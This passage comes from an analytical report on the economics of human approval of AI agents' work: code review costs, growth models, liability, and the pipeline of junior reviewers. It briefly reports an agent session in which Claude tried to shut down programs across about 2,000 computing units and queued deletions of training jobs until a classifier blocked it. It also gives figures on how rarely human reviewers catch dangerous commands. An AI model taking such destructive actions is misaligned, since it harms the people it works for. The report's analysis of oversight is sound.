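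The case for code review is stronger as a way to keep people informed. The same research found that code review is valuable mainly because it spreads knowledge and makes code easier to maintain. Monperrus replies that agents can explain each change on request, better than a busy colleague can. But an explanation helps only if somebody reads it, which uses some of the attention that the company hoped to save. Monperrus also admits that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with mentoring and pair programming, which also take time.

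These replacements could still take less time than reviewing everything. According to figures Monperrus cites, developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, or 40 to 60 hours a week for a team of ten. If the team instead spent ten hours a week going through how its software had changed, it would save 30 to 50 hours a week and somebody would still understand the system. Researchers could test whether such a team can repair a serious failure as quickly as one that reviews every change, for example by planting faults in both teams' software and timing the repairs.

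## How much economic value is forgone by keeping human approval?

The economic value forgone by keeping human approval is the value of the extra work agents could deliver without it, minus the losses that approval prevents. Suppose a company's agents deliver 100 pieces of work a week with approval and could deliver 125 without it, and each piece is worth $200. The company loses 25 × $200 = $5,000 of work a week by keeping approval. If dropping approval would let through errors that cost an extra $3,000 a week, the net forgone value is $2,000 a week. If those errors would cost $8,000, the company is $3,000 a week better off keeping approval.

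The forgone value also depends on what would replace the human reviewer. If a classifier let through $500 more in errors than the reviewer did, the net forgone value would be $4,500. If the classifier caught more errors than people do, as it did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the net forgone value could exceed the gross cost.

Nearly all the available estimates are gross, and most do not compare outcomes with and without human approval. They range from a 25% difference among one product's customers to a several-fold difference in GDP.

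### Letting agents act without asking

Anthropic reports that among business customers of Claude Code, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These people or their employers chose auto mode. Someone with a lot of work for agents has the most to gain from fewer interruptions, and would probably produce more pull requests in any mode.

A better comparison may come from August 2026, when auto mode became the default for Team plan customers but Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic planned to keep that difference for about a month. If output rose more among Team customers than Enterprise customers in that time, the new default would be a likely cause.

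The 25% could also be too low, because many people outside auto mode weren't approving every action, and someone who did might lose more. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all such requests.

Auto mode removes requests for permission to run commands, but people can still review the finished code. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents work in auto mode and engineers then review the pull requests. The extra 25% of pull requests therefore still has to wait for code review. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, 35.7% more pull requests came with 13.7% more finished tasks. At that ratio, 25% more pull requests would mean about 10% more finished tasks, and nobody has measured what those tasks are worth.

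### If review became as fast as coding

Woodruff reports two projections of software output to 2031 from the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper. If review keeps its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case (4.414/1.578). Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year.

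This is an estimate of the value lost to slow review. In the faster case, people could still approve every change, as long as each approval took much less of their time, which smaller changes and better tests might achieve. Woodruff worries that companies will instead let one model approve another's work, or set a target for how quickly changes merge. Either would shorten the time to approval, but managers might not find out for months whether anyone still understood the code.

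Abolishing review would have a different effect from speeding it up. Reviewers send back some bad code, so without them more changes would go out and more of those changes would be faulty. We can't work out from the 2.8 whether the benefit of the extra changes would outweigh the harm from the extra faults.

The projection also depends on estimates that changed a good deal between the August and November versions. A forecast for 2031 could change just as much with a few more months of data.

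Observed results provide a rough check. Among the developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, autocomplete and both kinds of agent together raised pull requests to 2.5 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times. If releases had kept up with pull requests, there would have been 1.9 times as many releases. That ratio is smaller than 2.8, and it reflects testing, release decisions and everything else between a pull request and a release, as well as review.

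The value of a company's software doesn't grow in proportion to the amount either, because the company presumably builds its most useful software first. If every doubling of the software raises its total value by 50%, then 2.8 times as much software is worth only 1.8 times as much.

### Tool World and Agent World

The broadest estimate, which covers a whole economy, comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND that compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as the average person, and firms add agents by buying more computing hardware.

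Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L_H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × [A × (L_H + ω × L_AI)]^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L_H is the number of human workers. L_AI is the number of AI agents, and ω, which ranges from 1 to 10, is how many workers each agent is worth. The exponent α, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, is 0.35.

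The two formulas differ only in the term for AI agents. If there were as many agents as people and each did one person's work, the amount of labor would double and output would be 2^0.65 times as high, a 57% increase, with the same machines and technology. Agents can keep multiplying after that, while the human population in the model grows by less than 1% a year. AI also raises A by speeding up research. In Tool World it makes human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive, and in Agent World the agents do research themselves.

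Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | No advanced AI | Tool World | Agent World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no advanced AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large. The median gap in annual growth is 2.6 points.

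The 3.8-point and 3.6-times figures are not as consistent as they first appear. Over 20 years, an economy growing 5.8% a year becomes 3.1 times as large and one growing 2.0% a year becomes 1.5 times as large, so Agent World would be only about twice the size of Tool World. At the median growth rates, it would be about 65% larger.

The average is higher because Agent World ends up thousands of times larger or more in a few runs. For example, if Agent World finished twice as large in 990 of 1,000 runs and 157 times as large in the other ten, the average would be 3.55. Sytsma calls the most extreme outcomes potentially implausible. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs.

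Tool World has no agents, so even the smaller gap does not measure the economic value forgone by keeping human approval. Tool World leaves out the programmer who reviews ten changes from ten agents. It also leaves out the accountant who finishes in half the time with AI's help, because its AI raises output only by helping researchers. This is why 20 years of AI make Tool World only 3% richer than an economy without it.

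Supervised agents could raise output by several times what Tool World allows for. Suppose agents take over 30% of all work, and people review every piece with the leverage of 4.6 from the earlier example. The same work then takes 0.7 + 0.3/4.6 = 77% of the hours, so output per hour of labor rises by 31%. In the Tool World formula, that would raise output by about 19% with no new machines. This would be a one-time gain and might take years to arrive.

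Agent World assumes that agents are safe and do what people want. Under that assumption, human reviewers would have no errors to catch, so requiring their approval would be pure waste. The gap between the two economies is therefore the benefit of having perfectly reliable agents instead of no agents.

Most of the variation in the gap comes from two other quantities, neither of which has much to do with whether a person approves the work. One is how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, which Sytsma varies by a factor of a thousand. The other is the share of GDP spent on computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%.

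Agent World's growth advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045 where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and it is slight where they make up less than a quarter. This does not show that people have to leave, because agents in the model reach 90% by outnumbering human researchers nine to one, not by replacing them. The model also assumes that no agent ever waits for a person, and that is the assumption that matters for approval.

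Human approval might also delay an economy like Agent World without preventing it. Sytsma estimates that if agents could start multiplying on their own one year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. However, the calculation moves the entire economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. By the same formula, an economy growing at 2% a year would gain about 20% of a year's GDP, so the part that depends on agents is probably closer to 40%.

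### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if production can't do without it and other work can't easily make up for it. An approval step is a weak link by design, because a rule reserves it for people no matter how good agents become.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes several models of this kind. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI can take over tasks in both production and research, but growth is slower than it could be because human labor improves slowly and the tasks depend on each other. Aghion, Jones and Jones likewise conclude that the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve limit growth.

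A short calculation shows how large the bound could be. Suppose 10% of the work has to stay human and machines do the other 90%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output compared with today is:

output = 1 / (0.1/h + 0.9/m)

Here h is how much of each human task gets done compared with today, and m is the same measure for each machine task. If the amount of each human task doesn't change, h is 1. As machines improve without limit, 0.9/m shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.1, or ten times today's level. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with m in place of the speed-up.

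With the same inputs, the formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a ceiling of a hundred. It assumes that everyone whose work is automated moves to the tasks humans still do. Ten times as many people then do those tasks, so h is 10 and the ceiling is ten times higher.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if nobody moves | Ceiling if everybody moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
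| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

The middle row uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimate for software. At that elasticity, output can rise more than twentyfold if former coders can become reviewers, but can only double if they cannot. Firms shifted labor from coding to review, but most reviewers already knew the code they were checking, so software probably falls between the two columns.

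An approval rule that reduces output only slightly this year can reduce it far more as machines improve, even before output nears its ceiling. Suppose approval is the 10% of work that stays human, and machines would do that part as well as the rest if the rule were removed. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no workers changing tasks, machines that do ten times as much would raise output to 5.3 times its original level with approval and ten times without it, so approval would cut output roughly in half. If machines did a hundred times as much, output would rise to 9.2 times its original level with approval and a hundred times without it, so approval would cut output by more than nine tenths.

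Still, an economy that grew tenfold in 20 years would grow by 12% a year, about twice the average for Agent World. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that even if regulation and people's preference for goods made by other people keep humans working in large parts of the economy, output could make massive temporary gains before those parts held it back.

The human share may also keep shrinking. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports that Davidson and colleagues (2026) show growth could accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In the calculation above, cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from ten to a hundred. Requiring people to approve every piece of work would stop the share from falling, but requiring approval only for risky work might allow most of the decline.

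### What would limit output next?

Removing one limit raises output only until production reaches the next one. Suppose agents can write 100 changes a week, reviewers can check 20, and release testers can handle 25. Removing review would raise output from 20 to 25, a gain of 25%. Anyone who ignored testing would expect output to rise fivefold.

In software, customer demand may be the next limit. Across the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Books may show the same pattern, since readers' time hasn't grown as fast as the number of titles. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022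 and 2025 while average quality fell.

People would also still have to say what they want, which is why leverage in the earlier example stopped at 16 even without review.

Physical limits matter more in an economy with billions of agents. Sytsma mentions electricity, cooling and chip manufacturing, and cites a forecast that AI data centers could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. The model has no explicit energy limit, so some of its fastest-growing economies might not have enough power to run their agents.

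Research has its own limit, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In the simulations where agents came to dominate research, technology at first advanced faster, but by around 2040 it was advancing more slowly than at the start. Growth recovered only once there were enough agents to outweigh the increasing difficulty. Real research also has to wait for experiments, and some scientists have growing backlogs of untested hypotheses.

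These limits reduce the gross cost of approval wherever output could grow only a little without approval before reaching them. The reduction may not last long, because approval becomes the limit again if a company hires more testers and finds more customers.

### Subtracting the losses

If dropping approval multiplies output by m, the company gains as long as the extra losses average less than 1 − 1/m of each piece's value. In the opening example, m is 1.25, so the break-even loss is 20%, or $40 on a $200 piece. If output rose 2.8 times, as in the projection for software, the break-even loss would be about 64%.

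Large mistakes are harder to account for. An average loss of $40 could come from a $400 repair to every tenth piece of work, which a company would soon notice. It could also come from one loss the size of Knight Capital's $460 million in every 11.5 million pieces. If disasters were that rare, the 196,212 pull requests that He and colleagues analyzed would have less than a 2% chance of including one.

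Reports of agents' errors rarely include a dollar cost. In the flagged sessions that Anthropic compared, a model rated harm from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database, but Anthropic gives no dollar figures. If an agent broke into a government health database, the full cost would include the investigation, any harm to patients whose data the agent reached, and the loss of public trust. The loss of trust might be the largest part and the hardest to estimate in dollars.

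The value of approval depends on how often reviewers catch dangerous actions, as well as on how much a breach costs. Suppose a breach costs $10 million and reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Approval then saves an average of $1.36 million per attempted breach. If each approval takes eight seconds and people's time costs $60 an hour, $1.36 million pays for about ten million approvals. Reviewing every command would therefore be worthwhile only if agents attempted such a breach more than about once in ten million commands, and nobody has published a reliable rate.

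Agents do attempt actions that would be expensive if nothing stopped them. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 of the company's computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. If 300 chips had each lost three days of work, at $3 per chip-hour, the loss would have been about $65,000. A classifier blocked the commands, so the case supports having some kind of check, but not necessarily a human one.

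Sytsma estimates how large the safety benefits of Tool World would have to be to make up for its slower growth across a whole economy. They would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times GDP in 2025, with the lower figure for a very cautious planner. If the growth gap persists after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

These amounts are smaller than they seem because they cover decades of output. The least cautious planner in the main calculation needs safety benefits of 2.8 times GDP, and a 10% chance that agents would destroy all output through 2045 would be enough to cancel Agent World's advantage for that planner. More cautious planners would give up the extra growth to avoid a smaller risk.

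That would be a reason to do without autonomous agents, a much stronger measure than requiring human approval of their work. Approval would have the same benefit only if it prevented the catastrophe. Reviewers who miss six of every seven dangerous commands might do little to prevent it, so requiring their approval could sacrifice much of the growth while leaving most of the risk in place.

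## Does replacing human labor require removing people from the loop?

Agents can partially substitute for human labor even if a person still approves every output. Suppose a company's employees write reports by hand. If agents take over the writing, and one person can specify and check as many reports as four people used to write, each report takes a quarter of the labor it did before. In general, if one reviewer covers the work of k people, labor per unit of output falls to 1/k of its previous level.

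Whether the 100 people keep their jobs depends on how much more customers buy when reports get cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Suppose labor is the company's only cost and it passes all its savings on to customers. The price falls to 1/k of its old level, so customers buy k^e times as much. Each report needs only 1/k as much labor, so employment changes by a factor of:

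k^e × 1/k = k^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Reports sold, if k is 4 | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Same as before | 25 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 50 |
| 1 | 4 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 200 |

So requiring human approval doesn't necessarily protect jobs. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, half the jobs disappear even though a person approves every report. With an elasticity of 1.5, the company needs twice as many people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) likewise note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic demand is.

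The formula's assumptions tend to produce high estimates of employment. If the computing for each report costs a quarter of what the original labor did, the price falls only by half. With an elasticity of 1.5, the company then needs 71 people instead of 200. If it keeps all the savings instead of lowering the price, it needs 25 people whatever the elasticity.

The company may also fail to find 100 more people who can review reports. If it keeps only 100 reviewers, output stops at four times the old level, although customers would buy eight times as much if the price fell to 25% of its old level. The price then falls only to about 40%, and if the difference goes to the reviewers, their pay rises by about 59%. To grow further with a person approving every report, the company has to find more reviewers or help each one cover more work. If it can do neither, it can grow only by sending out some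 reports without approval.

The strongest advocates of full substitution have this kind of growth in mind. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares two ways to clean rooms. One gives a human cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, but the cleaner still has to be in every room. The other uses humanoid robots that need no help, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers.

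Barnett and colleagues' comparison leaves out the case where a robot cleans the room alone and a person inspects it afterwards. If cleaning a room by hand takes 30 minutes and inspecting it takes two, a thousand rooms take 500 hours of human work by hand, 33 hours with robots and an inspector, and none with robots alone. Keeping the inspector therefore still saves about 93% of the labor. But a million rooms would need 33,000 hours of inspection, so they are right that the number of robots can grow without anyone hiring more people only if no one inspects their work.

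### What changes when AI can work alone?

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare AI that works alone with AI that only assists, using a model economy in which people differ in how much they know. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that person can solve. A worker who solves a problem produces one unit of output, and a worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each question takes up a share h of the solver's time. Workers get stuck on 1 − z of their problems, so one solver can support this many of them:

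n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with h at 0.5. A person can then support about 3.5 AI workers that each solve 42.5% of problems, or about 13 that each solve 85%. Better AI lets each person cover more work, much as a higher k does.

In this model, "autonomous" AI can do the work itself or answer questions, while "non-autonomous" AI can only answer people's questions. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because the model assumes there is far more computing power than people can use for advice. If AI can only advise, the rest sits idle.

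AI that only assists and autonomous AI benefit different people. If the AI solves 85% of problems, someone who can't solve any alone would earn 0.85 units with an AI that only assists, but 0.425 with an autonomous one. The AI that only assists can't be used for anything else, so its advice is free. An autonomous AI could produce 0.85 units by itself, so a company has to pay that much to use it as an adviser. It can advise two such people, who together produce 1.7 units and have 0.85 left to share.

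The most knowledgeable people earn more with autonomous AI, because it does their routine work and leaves them the problems it can't solve. Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulation restricting autonomy would reduce output but distribute income more equally.

However, autonomous AI workers in this model often send their hardest problems to human solvers, though some have nobody to ask. So the result supports letting AI do the work, as the programmer with ten changes already does, but it doesn't show that removing the programmer's approval would raise output.

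The model also leaves out the main reason for human approval. It assumes that AI workers always detect when they are stuck, and that an unsolved problem produces nothing instead of doing damage. If an agent can be wrong without detecting it, a person may have to check all its answers. If each check took as long as answering a question, a person could support only two AI workers, however good they were, instead of 13. Most of the leverage in the model therefore comes from assuming that agents reliably detect when they need help.

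Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always more work than people and AI can do, which rules out unemployment. Their results therefore cover wages and output, but not how many jobs would remain.

### Can companies that keep reviewers compete?

Partial review might not last if companies that skip it can undercut those that don't. At $100 an hour, the human time in the earlier leverage example costs $175 per accepted piece with full review and $50 without. If one in five unreviewed pieces is defective and review catches every defect, the extra $125 is worth paying only for customers who would lose more than $625 from a defect, and other customers are better off without review.

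Gwern expects competition to weaken human control even where people formally keep it. People who oversee a machine lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow GPS directions. Gwern's military example is the US drone program, which grew so important that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee the drones. According to Gwern, there were signs that operational pressure was leading those pilots to approve actions without properly reviewing them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the rise in silent approvals at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

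Barnett and colleagues go further and call full automation inevitable. They argue that societies can restrict a technology only if something else does the job about as well at a similar price. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, because nothing else was nearly as powerful. Restricting nuclear power was easier because coal and gas also produce electricity.

By that test, human review could survive where supervised agents cost about as much as unsupervised ones. Suppose the cleaning robot costs $10 a room and the inspector's two minutes cost $1. Inspection makes the room 10% more expensive, which a regulator could probably impose without much resistance. If the robot's cost falls to ten cents, inspection makes the room 11 times as expensive. The pressure to drop review therefore grows as agents get cheaper, even if reviewing takes no longer than before. Barnett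 and colleagues do allow that governments may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use. (They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for one there.)

Competition can also lead companies to skip reviews that are worth doing. Catalini and colleagues argue that a company will rationally skip verification when its own share of the possible loss is smaller than the cost of checking. They call the harm to everyone else a "Trojan Horse" externality. Faulty work can look like good work until its consequences arrive. For example, an agent might write code that passes every test but contains a security weakness deep in one of its components. Customers who can't see such flaws when they buy can't reward the company that checks more carefully.

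One of their examples is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. The losses built up on Zillow's own balance sheet, so the case shows how long errors can stay hidden, but it doesn't show that companies push the cost onto others.

### Liability, insurance and the duty to sign

Making companies pay for even part of the damage can restore their incentive to check. In the earlier example, a $10 review saved the company only $5 because the company bore a tenth of the loss. If the law made it bear a fifth, the review would save it $10 and so pay for itself.

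Liability works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A company worth $10 million that could cause a $1 billion loss has at most 1% of that loss at stake. Requiring it to buy insurance would help, provided the insurer charges more for unreviewed work. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start selling guarantees for what agents do, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They also want liability rules that make companies pay for rare disasters.

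An insurer would need a long record to set the right premium. To be 95% confident that disasters occur in fewer than one piece of work in a million, it would need about three million pieces without a disaster. Until then, it could require human review or charge every company the same premium. A flat premium would make skipping review more attractive, because the insurer would pay for the damage and companies that kept human review would get no discount.

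Customers can demand review too. A bank buying software can require in the contract that a named engineer approve each change, so a cheaper supplier without reviewers can't win the work. Legal duties go further because they bind all competitors under the same law. If every lawyer in a court has to certify AI-drafted text, no law firm there can lawfully undercut the others by skipping this step. Such duties are therefore more stable than one company's own policy. However, they don't bind rivals in other countries, and people can sign without reading carefully.

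### Where will future reviewers come from?

Even a company that wants to keep reviewers may eventually run out of people who can do the job. Many experts learned by doing the routine work that agents are now taking over. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop" and model it as follows:

change in experience = δ × E^γ × (P + σS)^(1 − γ) − d × experience

E is time spent on education, P is time spent on practical work, and S is time spent practicing in simulations. The simulations' realism, σ, runs from 0 to 1, and γ is the importance of education relative to practice. The constant δ sets how fast people learn, and d is how fast experience disappears.

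Suppose education and practice matter equally, so γ is 0.5, and practical work falls by three quarters with no simulations to replace it. Experience then gradually falls to half its old level. Simulations can make up for this, but if an hour of simulation teaches half as much as an hour of real work, replacing 15 lost hours a week takes 30 hours of simulation. Somebody also has to pay for those hours, whereas junior employees used to earn a wage while they learned.

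Catalini and colleagues add that today's reviewers face a "Codifier's Curse", in which their work helps make them unnecessary. When an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes training data for the next agent, which should then repeat fewer of the mistakes and need less review. An expert who refuses to make corrections gains little, because another will sell the same knowledge.

Hiring fewer junior employees doesn't have to cause a shortage of reviewers later. Suppose a company needs 100 experts and each stays for 25 years, so it has to train four new ones a year. If each expert can cover four times as much work and total output stays the same, the company needs only 25 experts and has to train only one a year. A shortage develops if junior hiring falls by more than the need for experts, or if demand for the work grows.

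*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows how automation could slow the spread of knowledge even if every beginner still has a job. In this model, beginners learn by working alongside experts and end up as skilled as their mentors. When machines take over entry-level tasks, the best experts hire fewer beginners, and the rest go to work for weaker experts. Output rises at once because machines are more productive and more experts can run projects. But fewer beginners learn from the best experts, so later growth is lower.

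In Ide's example, automation immediately raises output by about 68% but lowers growth from about 30% to 10% per generation. By the third generation, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. Ide chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't a forecast.

Beginners can't solve this by paying for a place with a better mentor. They have no savings and can't borrow against what they will learn, so they can offer only their labor, which automation makes less valuable. The experts consider what a beginner produces today but not the full value that the beginner's training will have for others.

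The result can reverse if automation also cuts the time experts spend supervising each project. The best experts could then run more projects and take on more beginners in total, even with fewer on each project. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the more pessimistic result better, possibly because there is a strict limit to how much an expert can attend to. So if human review is a tight limit, it may also restrict how many beginners can learn from the best experts.

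### Are companies hiring fewer beginners?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in other occupations. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

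The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, not from people losing or leaving their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, which fits the worry about lost training. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present the gap as an effect of AI. Exposed occupations had already diverged from others at times before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks after controlling for education.

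Past recessions are another reason for caution. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) measured how far young workers had fallen behind older ones in exposed industries, relative to the same gap in other industries. By the end of 2025, this relative decline was about 16%. Using the same classification of industries, they found declines of about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. In those recessions, however, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, and this time they apparently haven't.

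Studies of job advertisements conflict, perhaps because they cover different periods. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites more recent figures from the job site Indeed, which show that US entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose by 14.7%. Beginners also had to compete with workers who had at least ten years' experience, who submitted 30% of applications for entry-level jobs.

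Studies that compare companies by AI use also disagree. Ide cites research by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at US companies that adopted generative AI fell by 9% relative to other companies, with no effect on senior staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a UK study that found a similar pattern in hiring. In Denmark, however, the decline for young workers was no larger in workplaces that encouraged AI use than in others, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

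South Korea may be the most extreme case in software. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that its leading technology companies have stopped recruiting beginners in large annual groups, and that only 4.4% of IT job postings were for entry-level positions. But total IT postings fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, so AI may explain little of this.

It seems fairly likely that beginners are finding it harder to get into these occupations, but it is much less certain that AI is the main cause. For the supply of reviewers, the cause matters less than whether the beginners who can't get in learn the work somewhere else, which employment figures don't show. Someone who couldn't get a first job in 2024 might have become an experienced reviewer around 2034, so it is too early to see a shortage in the data.

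### Should people slow the agents down?

A company can accept less work from its agents instead of finding more reviewers or dropping review. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues for this in *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post from February 2026. He says that machines can't carry responsibility, so the people who do must be able to understand what the machines produce. If work arrives faster than they can understand it, the backlog keeps growing until much of it is too out of date to use.

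OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting when Ronacher wrote. At ten reviews a day, clearing them would take more than 250 days, even if no more arrived. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting them for a while.

Slowing the inflow reduces output very little if everything needs review anyway. Suppose twelve pieces a day arrive for the reviewer in the earlier queueing example, who can check ten. If the company accepts only nine, the average piece gets through in a day. Of the three pieces turned away each day, only one would have been reviewed. The company can also choose the nine most useful pieces, which is difficult with a long queue.

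Ronacher's argument is weaker as a reason for reviewing everything, because people can be responsible for work they haven't examined. In Ronacher's example from the industrial revolution, responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, which simply replaced it. Something similar might happen with software, although Ronacher doesn't see how. Replacement works for cloth because the customer can see the fault and a new piece makes up for it. It could work for a small app, but replacing faulty software wouldn't make up for a leak of customers' medical records.

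Some people would give up much more output to keep human control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people rise with the control given to an agent. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, people decide which functions an agent has, and the agent decides which ones to use, when and how. At the fifth, which they want developers to avoid, the agent can write and run new code beyond any limits set in advance.

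They agree that agents become more useful with more autonomy, but judge that systems under partial human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They base this on a review of products and research, and don't estimate how much output the world would lose. They argue that some possible harms, including deaths, are serious enough to justify a loss of output. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, so they count delaying it as a harm. How much human review would delay those cures depends on whether reviewers or something else, such as clinical trials, would hold up the research.

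Mitchell and colleagues also list job losses among the risks of using agents in place of employees. Keeping agents below the fifth level wouldn't prevent those losses, since a company whose reviewers each cover the work of four people may need only half its staff. Mitchell and colleagues' safety argument doesn't depend on people approving every action. An agent without a function for deleting a database can't call one, even if the person watching has stopped paying attention.
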